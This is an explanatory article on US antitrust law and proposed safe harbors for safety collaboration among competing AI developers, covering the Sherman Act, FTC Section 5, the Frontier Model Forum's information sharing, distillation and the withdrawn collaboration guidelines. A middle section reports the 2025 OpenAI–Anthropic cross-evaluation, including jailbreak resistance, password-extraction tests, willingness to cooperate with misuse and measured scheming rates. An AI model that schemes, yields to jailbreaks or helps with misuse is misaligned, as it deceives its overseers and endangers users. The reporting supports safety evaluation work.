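# Antitrust safe harbors for AI safety collaboration among competing developers

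## What antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on, and what a safe harbor changes

An antitrust safe harbor is a rule stating in advance that conduct meeting set conditions will not violate competition law, or that courts will judge it more leniently. In the United States, the idea has come up for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies compete for customers and staff, but some also want to cooperate on safety by testing each other's models for dangerous abilities, sharing incident reports, and perhaps agreeing to hold back a model that fails a test. Agreements between competitors are suspect under US antitrust law. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for official guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead,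 2025) quotes the request. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cast doubt on the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

How much protection competing AI developers need depends on what the law already forbids. Two AI companies commit a crime if they agree on the price they will charge business customers. The same companies could very probably agree to test their models together for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon without breaking any law. The main antitrust statute covers both kinds of agreement between competitors in a single sentence.

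### The elements of a Section 1 violation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would forbid almost any commercial contract, since a contract always restrains the people who sign it. In 1911, in the case that broke up Standard Oil, the Supreme Court interpreted the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that separate firms made an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade.

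An agreement need not be written or signed. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, which Felstead quotes, requires an understanding or "meeting of the minds" between at least two actual or potential competitors. The agreement is itself the offense, so two companies that agree on a price have broken the law even if they never charge it. A company that raises its price after seeing a rival do so has not made an agreement, even if both end up charging the same. Nor has a developer that reads a rival's published test results and decides alone to delay a model.

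The firms must also be separate. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one firm, so Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind can agree on prices. Two rival developers do not become one firm just by setting up a joint body to make their decisions. In *American Needle* (2010), the Court refused to treat the National Football League's teams as one firm, even though they had pooled their trademark licensing in a jointly owned company.

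Both example agreements easily pass these two tests, so only the word "unreasonably" separates the joint test from the price agreement.

### How courts decide what is unreasonable

Courts skip the inquiry for some agreements. Under the per se rule, an agreement among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output is normally illegal, whatever its effects or the reasons for it. The rationale is that such agreements harm competition so often that examining each one would waste effort. A federal appeals court, in a passage Felstead cites, called this the rule's "virtue/vice". The two companies that fixed a price could not defend themselves by showing that the price was fair, that their market share was small, or that they meant to spend the extra revenue on safety research.

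The per se list poses a problem for AI safety because it includes output restrictions, meaning agreements among competitors to make, develop or release less, or later. Joint testing doesn't restrict output, but an agreement to stop training when a test goes badly does, on its face. Such an agreement is harder to excuse because the Supreme Court refused, in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), to accept public safety as a defense for a ban on competitive bidding. But in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football broadcasts, the Court declined to apply the per se rule to what was plainly a limit on output, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some restraints.

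Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, a case-by-case inquiry into whether an agreement does competition more harm than good. The Supreme Court set out its shifting burdens in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint substantially harms competition in a relevant market, through higher prices, lower output or worse quality, for example.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show a procompetitive reason for the restraint.
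3. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

Many courts then weigh whatever harms and benefits remain.

A plaintiff challenging the joint bioweapons test would probably fail at the first step, because running the same hazardous-biology questions on two models seems unlikely to raise the price of either. If the case went further, the companies could argue that pooling their tests avoids duplicated work and gives customers a more reliable product. They would be wise to frame it that way, because courts applying the rule of reason weigh benefits to competition, and a lower chance of a pandemic, however valuable, is not obviously one.

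Courts sometimes take a "quick look", an approach between the per se rule and the rule of reason. They use it when "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that the arrangement would hurt customers, as the Supreme Court put it in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The plaintiff then doesn't have to provide detailed proof about the market, and the defendants must justify the arrangement from the outset. In practice the three standards overlap, and much antitrust litigation is about which one applies.

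An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Courts judge it under the rule of reason, even where the same promise would be illegal per se on its own. The idea goes back to an 1898 opinion by William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge, in *Addyston Pipe*. Suppose each company in the joint test promises not to use what it learns about the other's unreleased model to improve its own products. That promise limits how the two compete, but it is ancillary to the project because neither would open an unreleased model to a rival without it. Now suppose the same contract also fixes what both will charge for access to the models once they pass. The testing does not need that term, and courts can judge it separately from the rest of the contract, so including it in a safety agreement does not make it lawful.

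So the joint test already falls under the rule of reason, which is more favorable to defendants than per se rules but makes rulings much harder to predict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) reproduces a 1972 passage in which the Supreme Court acknowledged that without per se rules, business people would have little to help them predict what courts will find legal.

### What Section 5 adds

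The FTC has its own statute, the FTC Act of 1914, whose Section 5 forbids "unfair methods of competition", a phrase Congress left undefined. Conduct that violates the Sherman Act also violates Section 5, and the FTC brings most of its competition cases on that basis. How much further Section 5 goes is disputed. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that the FTC need not rest its findings on antitrust considerations alone. When the agency then tried to use this freedom, appeals courts threw out its orders in three cases between 1980 and 1984, involving lumber, airline schedules and gasoline additives. The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants the power confined, says the courts' reasons included the lack of clear criteria for telling proper conduct from improper and the inability of businesses to conform to the FTC's standards.

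The least contested extra use is against invitations to collude. If one company proposes a price agreement and the other ignores it, no agreement exists and Section 1 does not apply, but the FTC treats the unaccepted offer as an unfair method of competition. It has brought such cases against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, in 2006, the truck-rental company U-Haul in 2010, and several smaller firms since. The Valassis case was based on remarks its chief executive made on a call with stock analysts, so a public statement can count as an invitation. An unaccepted proposal can also be attempted monopolization under Section 2 of the Sherman Act if it would have given the two companies joint control of a market, which was the theory behind a 1984 case against American Airlines.

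If one of the two AI companies emails the other "we'll go to $30 if you will," the email can violate Section 5 even if nobody answers it. An email proposing that they jointly test their models for bioweapons risks would not be a violation on this theory, because it invites the other company to do something lawful. An email proposing that both delay their next release is a harder case, because it depends on whether the delay itself would be illegal.

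Only the FTC can enforce this part of Section 5. Congress left it out of the statutory definition of "antitrust laws", and private plaintiffs can sue only for violations of laws within that definition. A customer or rival who thinks a safety project is unfair, but cannot prove a Sherman Act or Clayton Act violation, cannot bring a federal competition suit.

FTC policy on Section 5 has changed with elections. In 2015 the agency adopted a one-page statement tying its use of the section to the rule of reason. The FTC (2021) rescinded it, calling it a constraint on the agency's authority, and in November 2022 issued a 16-page replacement. The new statement covers more conduct, uses words such as "coercive" and "exploitative", and no longer focuses on the rule of reason. Lina Khan, then the chair, argued in *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition* that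 Congress in 1914 had created new law as well as a new agency to enforce it. The 2022 statement was still in effect in April 2026, according to the Chamber of Commerce, which doubts that the present commissioners agree with it.

Ferguson (2026) said in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the meaning of "unfair" still troubles the FTC, the courts and businesses. In September 2026 another commissioner, Mark Meador, described ambitious plans for the agency's standalone Section 5 authority, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*. A safety project that would survive the rule of reason under Section 1 could therefore still face some risk under Section 5, at least in theory.

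### Who can sue, and for what

The Justice Department can bring civil cases and is the only body that can bring criminal ones. A company convicted under Section 1 faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The statute allows these penalties for any Section 1 violation, but the department has long reserved Section 1 prosecutions for per se offenses such as price fixing, so executives who approve joint testing of AI models for bioweapons risks have little reason to worry about prison.

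In civil cases, the federal government mostly obtains court orders. It can ask a judge to end an agreement or forbid its repetition, but, as Ferguson pointed out, it generally cannot recover money for citizens injured by an antitrust violation. When the government itself is injured, it can claim three times its loss under the U.S. Code's *Suits by United States; amount of recovery; prejudgment interest*. This would apply if the two companies had fixed the price of a model that federal agencies buy.

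A federal provision, published on GovInfo, lets state attorneys general sue on behalf of their states' residents, again for triple damages. States can also seek injunctions, according to the law-book chapter *§6.2 A. Federal Law*. Most states also have their own antitrust statutes, so an agreement that is safe from every federal claim may still be challenged under state law.

Private plaintiffs bring most of the cases. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation can recover three times the loss, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. Another section, *Injunctive relief for private parties; exception; costs*, lets them ask a court to prevent a threatened harm. If the price agreement cost customers $100 million, the two companies would owe $300 million, and under joint and several liability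 the customers could collect all of it from either one.

The joint test carries a different risk. The most likely plaintiff is a rival left out of the project, or a customer who believes the testing delayed a product. Their case would be weak under the rule of reason, but even a weak case can mean years of document requests and expert reports. Felstead argues that the potential for antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating, even when their fear of breaking the law is not well founded. That is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives, and the companies that make it also stand to gain from a safe harbor.

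### Four kinds of protection

Proposals for a safe harbor often fail to distinguish between protections that work quite differently. For each protection, the table shows what possible plaintiffs could still do about conduct that meets its conditions.

| Protection | Justice Department | FTC | State attorneys general | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Cannot win a civil or criminal case | Cannot win, if the exemption covers Section 5 | Cannot win under federal law; state law depends on the wording | Same as the states |
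| Guaranteed rule of reason | Can sue, but must prove harm to competition; prosecution becomes unlikely | Can sue, but loses the per se shortcut | Can sue, but must prove harm to competition | Can sue, but must prove harm to competition |
| Reduced damages | Can still prosecute or seek an injunction | Can still seek an order | Can sue, for smaller damages | Can sue, for smaller damages |
| Promise of non-enforcement | Holds back if it made the promise | Holds back if it made the promise | Can sue as before | Can sue as before |

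A full exemption changes what is illegal. Congress wrote one in 2015 for sharing cybersecurity information. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes its provision that exchanging threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". With a similar statute for safety testing, the two companies could ask a judge to dismiss a suit over their bioweapons test early, before the costly evidence stage. The usual definition of "antitrust laws" omits Section 5's ban on unfair methods of competition, so an exemption that uses the phrase without broadening it would still let the FTC act. The exemption also needs to mention state antitrust law separately. Because an exemption also blocks suits by people with genuine injuries, a loosely drafted one would leave customers without a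 remedy if the companies used their safety meetings to discuss prices.

A guarantee of rule-of-reason treatment would still let plaintiffs sue, but they could no longer win by proving a per se violation, which is the quickest way. The model is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a statute for joint research and development. The guarantee would add less for the bioweapons test than it seems to, because a court would very likely apply the rule of reason anyway. It would help most with arrangements that a court might otherwise condemn per se, especially an agreed pause, but the Act currently excludes agreements that restrict output. Litigation would also remain expensive. Ferguson, speaking of the government's own cases, put expert costs alone in the tens of millions of dollars and said that some kinds of cases take many years.

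The same Act reduces damages by limiting plaintiffs who sue over qualifying projects to their actual losses. For a $100 million loss, the companies would pay $100 million instead of $300 million. This discourages speculative suits, because plaintiffs can recover only a third as much and their cases are no easier to win. The Act doesn't prevent injunctions, so a rival could still ask a court to stop the joint test, which may be what the rival wanted.

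A promise of non-enforcement is the easiest protection to get because it needs no act of Congress, and for that reason Felstead regards new guidance as a more immediate route than legislation. The promise can be made in general guidelines, with "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to do harm, or in a business review letter, in which the Justice Department responds to a particular proposal. It does not bind courts, though they may find the agency's reasoning persuasive. Nor does it bind states or private plaintiffs, who hold most of the claims for damages.

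The promise can also lapse. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaborations in December 2024, and by March 2026 they were asking for public comment on new ones, as the law-firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (March 3, 2026) noted. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court has since struck down the rule that a president could remove FTC commissioners only for cause, which makes the FTC's promises depend more on who is president. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the commissioner who lost the case, said at an August 2026 conference that the old protection had pushed chairs toward bipartisan compromises, which lasted longer, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur's Report: The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Other panelists credited the agency's customs more than the legal rule. Lawyers at the firm Wiley, summarized in Law360's *FTC's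 Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, expect enforcement to respond more to changes of administration. A ten-year joint testing program would span at least two presidential elections, and after each one a company relying on an agency's promise would have to check whether it still held.

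## Safety work that AI companies already share, and what they say antitrust law holds back

Competing AI companies already do some safety work together, with no exemption or special guidance to protect them, and they say they would do more if antitrust law were clearer. The cooperation is easy to document, but it is much harder to show that antitrust law is what limits it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

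AI companies share safety work mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026).

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum had spent about a year working out its scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary, and only members take part. The agreement covers:

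- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who may be behind them and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

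Most of the safety information that AI companies share is far from the kind that raises antitrust concerns. A rival that receives a jailbreak warning learns which defense failed, but not what the developer plans to charge. Sharing information about capabilities is more sensitive, because a company that reports a dangerous ability in an unreleased model also reveals something about how advanced that model is.

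In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information of all these types, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The update gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, or whether any company changed a model as a result. Felstead had noted a few months earlier that the Forum had published very little about how the sharing works.

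As of August 2026, the developers outside the arrangement included Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all startups and smaller companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Their absence matters for safety because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

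### The 2025 OpenAI–Anthropic exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public developer interface and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

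The Claude models did well at obeying a developer's hidden instructions when a user tried to override them. Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score on a test of whether a model could be tricked into revealing a secret password. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates overall in testing.

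Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse.

These results aren't a reliable ranking of the two companies' models. OpenAI knew its own systems better than Anthropic's. In one set of tests, it reused prompts that people had devised to defeat OpenAI models, so the tests could have missed weaknesses in Claude. Both companies chose difficult scenarios, and OpenAI cautioned that the results did not represent how models misbehave in ordinary use. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had replaced its models in ChatGPT with GPT-5.

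The exercise carried very little antitrust risk because the models were already on the market, neither company limited what it would sell, and both published their findings. It shows that rivals will cooperate under those conditions, but it is little evidence of whether they would give each other access to unreleased models. That would be more useful for safety and would require tighter rules on how each company could use what it learned.

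The two companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic said at the time that it expected closely coordinated efforts to be "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists no second exchange through July 2026, although a private one would not appear there.

The index does list several studies in which Anthropic tested other companies' models. One, from October 2025, used more than 300,000 queries to compare models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A company can run such a study without asking its rivals, so the study involves no agreement that Section 1 could restrict. For models already on the market, formal exchanges add little to what each company can do alone, which may be why they are rare.

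### Where the antitrust explanation comes from

Researchers raised the antitrust problem before the Forum existed. In 2021 Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how cooperation on responsible AI development could conflict with competition law, and how companies might reduce that risk. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, included a narrow antitrust safe harbor for safety and security collaboration in a list of tentative ideas for US AI policy.

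In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued that without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious in-house lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees" (quoted in Just Security). Events have only partly supported this prediction. Within about a year, the Forum's members had agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities, but through a channel that lawyers had spent months designing rather than through direct calls between researchers.

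The Just Security article makes the fullest case that antitrust concerns deter safety collaboration. It was written by people who work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a 2026 bill to protect such collaboration. The article reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns in off-the-record discussions. On this account, the need for legal review can deter sharing even if lawyers forbid nothing. A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model has to wait while lawyers review the particular facts, and a busy researcher may decide not to ask. Small companies would find this harder because they have fewer lawyers.

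That is a plausible account of how large companies work, but readers have to take it on trust because the employees are anonymous. The people reporting what they said also want the bill to pass.

Anthropic publicly requested guidance in 2024, and Just Security says OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also suggested that antitrust concerns are a barrier. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for "clearer frameworks and protections" for information sharing. The next month, Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that clarity about distillation would be especially valuable.

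These requests show what the companies want, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies would do if they got it, because asking takes almost no effort. A request for guidance is more credible than one for an exemption, since guidance can also set out what companies must not do. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, some AI companies have asked for much more, approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

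### Distillation as a test of the claim

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported that Chinese developers do this to their models on a large scale, in violation of their terms of service. The copy gains much of the original's ability but not necessarily its safeguards.

This makes distillation a good test of the antitrust explanation. In much safety work, a company that helps its rivals gives up an advantage, but all the leading US developers lose when someone copies their models cheaply. Rivalry therefore gives them less reason to withhold help from each other. If they still don't cooperate, fear of antitrust law becomes a more likely cause.

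Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts. Just Security's statement that US companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop the copying is therefore too strong.

Two months after the Bloomberg report, Meserole said under oath that antitrust law had forced the Forum to be fairly conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation. "We have not had a conversation about how to counter ..." he said, citing existing antitrust concerns (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

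This is the best single piece of evidence for a deterrent effect. Meserole was in a position to know what the Forum's members had discussed, and he named a specific conversation they had not had. His explanation deserves more caution, because the companies that fund the Forum would benefit from clearer protection. He also spoke only for the Forum, so two members could have discussed countermeasures privately.

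The distinction he drew roughly follows a legal one. To identify distillation, companies might compare suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use. To counter it, they might agree to block the same customers, but courts have sometimes condemned joint refusals to deal as illegal per se. They might also all limit a new model to trusted partners for its first few months, which Just Security acknowledges could resemble an output restriction. Careful lawyers would probably allow companies to compare accounts but worry about joint blocking and limited releases.

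The same distinction also separates cheap cooperation from expensive cooperation, which weakens the test. Companies can compare suspicious accounts at little cost, but blocking customers or delaying a full release loses them revenue, and a developer outside the agreement could take the business. Even a company with no fear of antitrust law might therefore share its detection data and do nothing more.

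The size of the threat from distillation affects how much the companies should want to cooperate. Meserole said that the US lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, and that he thought distillation had contributed. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should first ask how much distillation contributes. If it contributes little, the companies may have had no pressing reason to discuss countermeasures.

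### Secrecy, rivalry and a convenient excuse

Commercial secrecy could limit sharing even without antitrust law. A developer that gives rivals full details of a distillation attempt may reveal who its customers are, how they use its models and how it catches abuse. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026), who favors sharing threat intelligence, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that concerns about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information about risks from governments and the public. Her warning does not establish that companies have used those concerns as an excuse.

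Rivalry is better documented than antitrust law as a barrier to cooperation. On August 1, 2025, less than four weeks before the joint test results came out, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's programming interface. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reported that Anthropic had found OpenAI engineers using its coding tool to test GPT-5, which it considered a breach of its terms. An OpenAI spokesperson said the access had allowed standard benchmarking and safety improvements. Antitrust law played no part in the dispute, and a safe harbor would not have settled the companies' disagreement about where safety testing ended and competition began. Just Security, which calls antitrust fear a central factor, concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

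A more cynical explanation is that companies use the law as a respectable excuse for not doing what they don't want to do anyway, and as a pretext for seeking protection they could use commercially. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". The Trump administration's phrase, "moat-digging", implies that the companies want to keep out competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has expressed similar doubts. The critics are right that the companies have something to gain from an exemption, but the companies could still be afraid of being sued, so self-interest alone doesn't show that the fear is false.

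Antitrust specialists tend to think the law already leaves considerable room for safety collaboration. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller says frontier companies have more scope for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance. One said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

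These opinions address what the law permits, not whether companies fear it. One of the Chamber's experts rejected an exemption but accepted that fear of legal risk could discourage beneficial conduct. In 2014, the agencies found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust, even though the agencies considered legitimate sharing lawful. Fear of antitrust law can therefore deter companies even where the legal danger is small, although the cybersecurity case doesn't show how strong this effect is in AI.

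### Evidence that would separate the explanations

What companies tell the government can help show whether antitrust law keeps them from sharing information with rivals. A developer that reports a distillation campaign to a federal agency is not making an agreement with a competitor, so Section 1 gives it no reason to stay silent. Many developers already have voluntary arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models. A company that withholds the same details from both the government and its rivals is more likely to be motivated by secrecy than by antitrust law. If it withholds them only from its rivals, the reason could be either antitrust law or rivalry.

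The Forum announced its agreement about three months after the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on competitor collaboration, so losing that reassurance did not stop its members from signing. This is only modest evidence against the antitrust explanation, since negotiations had begun earlier and the old guidelines did not mention AI. A better test would be new guidance that states plainly which joint measures against distillation are lawful. If the Forum's members still did not discuss those measures a year later, it would be hard to attribute the lack of discussion to antitrust law.

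The most direct evidence that antitrust law holds back safety work would be a record of a company's lawyers rejecting a specific project on antitrust grounds. Neither Meserole nor Just Security provides one. A developer could create something close to it by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, because the request would have to describe the proposed project. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too long for an urgent security flaw. The delay matters for a newly discovered jailbreak, but less for distillation, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all publicly described by February 2026.

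## The federal collaboration guidelines, withdrawn in 2024 and now under review

In April 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department issued their first joint guidelines on a broad range of agreements among competitors, explaining how they would judge companies' plans to work with a competitor. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They have been considering a replacement since February 2026, and several groups have asked them to include a safe harbor for AI safety work.

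### How the agencies judged a collaboration

The agencies issued the guidelines partly because they thought that antitrust law's reputation for hostility to agreements among competitors might deter useful projects. AI companies make much the same complaint today. FTC and DOJ's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) set out a sequence of questions:

1. Is the agreement of a kind that almost always raises prices or reduces output? If so, the agencies would challenge it as illegal per se, unless it was reasonably necessary to a project in which the companies really combined their work.
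2. If not, what is its business purpose, and has it already done harm?
3. If there is still cause for concern, how large are the participants' market shares, can they still compete outside the project, and could new companies enter the market?
4. If harm looks likely, do the benefits outweigh it? The companies had to substantiate the benefits, and the agencies ignored any that the companies could have achieved by practical and significantly less restrictive means.

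The analysis of a joint test of two AI models for bioweapons risks would probably not have reached the fourth question, because each company would still set its own prices and release dates. The sensitive part is what each company learns about the other's unreleased model. The agencies worried more about the sharing of current and future plans than of historical information, and more about one company's data than about aggregated data. They suggested precautions, such as keeping marketing staff out of a research project or giving sensitive information only to an independent third party.

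The agencies expressly left out harm to rivals outside a collaboration, so the guidelines did not cover the complaint of a startup excluded from a joint AI safety testing program. The agencies also left out the effects of setting standards, so the guidelines gave little help to developers who wanted to agree on a common safety standard.

The agencies were wary of any agreement that slowed research. They thought harm was more likely when only companies with specialized assets could do the research, a condition that reasonably describes training frontier models. In one hypothetical example, the three main makers of flashlight batteries can each produce a battery that lasts 100 years. Each would profit from being first to sell it, but they would earn less in total if all three did, so they agree to keep using a component that rules out the new battery. The agencies said they would probably challenge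 this agreement as illegal per se, because the companies were not collaborating on anything and had only agreed not to make a product. AI developers could have a much better motive for a coordinated pause, but a good motive is not a defense under the per se rule.

### The safety zones, applied to leading AI developers

The guidelines had two safety zones, which were sets of conditions under which the agencies promised not to challenge a project "absent extraordinary circumstances". The market-share zone covered projects whose participants, together with the project itself, held no more than 20% of each market in which the project might affect competition. In the agencies' example, two companies with 6% each and a joint venture with 3% qualify because their combined share is 15%. A third company with 6% would raise the total to 21%, and the project would no longer qualify.

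The research zone applied if at least three independently controlled research efforts outside the project had the necessary assets and the incentive to do research that was a close substitute for the project's. To decide whether outside research was a close substitute, the agencies considered its scale, funding, staff and timing, and whether it could lead to a commercial product.

Suppose six developers, A to F, sell access to frontier models, with shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 8%, 7% and 5%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's share. A joint testing body that sells no models adds nothing to the total.

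| Members of the testing venture | Combined share (illustrative) | In the market-share zone? | Developers left outside | In the research zone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 80% | No | D, E and F | Only if all three are close substitutes |
| A and B | 60% | No | C, D, E and F | If at least three are close substitutes |
| All six | 100% | No | None | No |
| D, E and F | 20% | Yes | A, B and C | Yes, if A, B and C are close substitutes |

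A and B each exceed 20% alone, so no venture that includes either can use the market-share zone. The zone protects only the three smallest developers, whose models are probably not the ones that most need testing. A broader market definition would lower everyone's share. But the agencies defined markets by asking whether buyers would switch if prices rose, and customers who need the most capable models may have few alternatives. A project also had to meet the limit in every affected market, so a developer with a small share of chatbot subscriptions could still disqualify a project if it had a large share of coding tools.

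It is harder to say whether the research zone would apply. If A, B and C work together, it would apply only if D, E and F are all serious competitors in frontier research, and one that lacks computing power or is far behind might not count. Chinese developers might count instead, since the rule did not require the other researchers to be American. But Meserole estimates that foreign models trail US ones by several months, and timing was one of the agencies' criteria.

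The venture would be more likely to qualify for the research zone if the relevant research were safety testing rather than model development, because universities and specialist testing companies could then count as competing researchers. They would still need the staff, money and access to do comparable work. The zone covered only harm to competition in research, so the agencies could still object that the venture raised the price of the models.

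Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, so even D, E and F could not have used their small share to protect a price agreement. The agencies could also still challenge conduct within a zone, as the Justice Department noted in a paper describing the zones. Falling outside both zones did not make a project suspect, and the agencies wrote that many such projects were good for competition or neutral. The leading AI developers therefore lost little when the zones were withdrawn, since they probably could not have used the more general one. These developers lost more when the agencies withdrew their detailed explanation of what they would look for.

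### The December 2024 withdrawal

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* lists the four reasons the agencies gave for withdrawing the guidelines. The guidelines did not reflect later court decisions, and they relied on policy statements that the agencies had since abandoned, which risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes". Their analytical methods were out of date, and they did not address newer technologies and business practices, including artificial intelligence and pricing algorithms.

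Some of this was plainly true. A separate statement by FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya lists the court decisions and superseded documents that the agencies cited, including *American Needle* and merger guidelines from the 1990s. But the agencies did not replace the guidelines. They advised companies to read the statutes and case law, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). They left in force a 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information.

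The FTC voted 3–2 to withdraw the guidelines. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the commission was acting "a mere 40 days" before a new president took office. He accepted that the FTC should revisit its nonbinding guidance from time to time, but thought it was too late for the outgoing commission to do so. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that withdrawal without a replacement left businesses "grasping in the dark".

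The claim that the safety zones had no basis in statute is a weak reason for abolishing them. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that the zones did not change the law or grant immunity, and that the agencies used them only to tell companies which cases they did not plan to bring. An agency with limited staff has to choose its cases anyway, and it doesn't need a special statute to publish those choices. The better argument for withdrawal is that the guidelines had fallen behind the case law, so companies could no longer rely on them.

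### The 2026 inquiry

On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidance and what it should cover. The Justice Department said it would build on the 2000 version. Its examples of possible topics included joint licensing, pricing algorithms, data sharing and labor collaborations, but not AI safety. The agencies later extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026).

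The replacement guidelines were still pending in mid-August, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). In mid-November, antitrust experts were still discussing AI safety guidance as something the agencies might provide. Companies therefore seem to have had no new guidelines to rely on by early December 2026.

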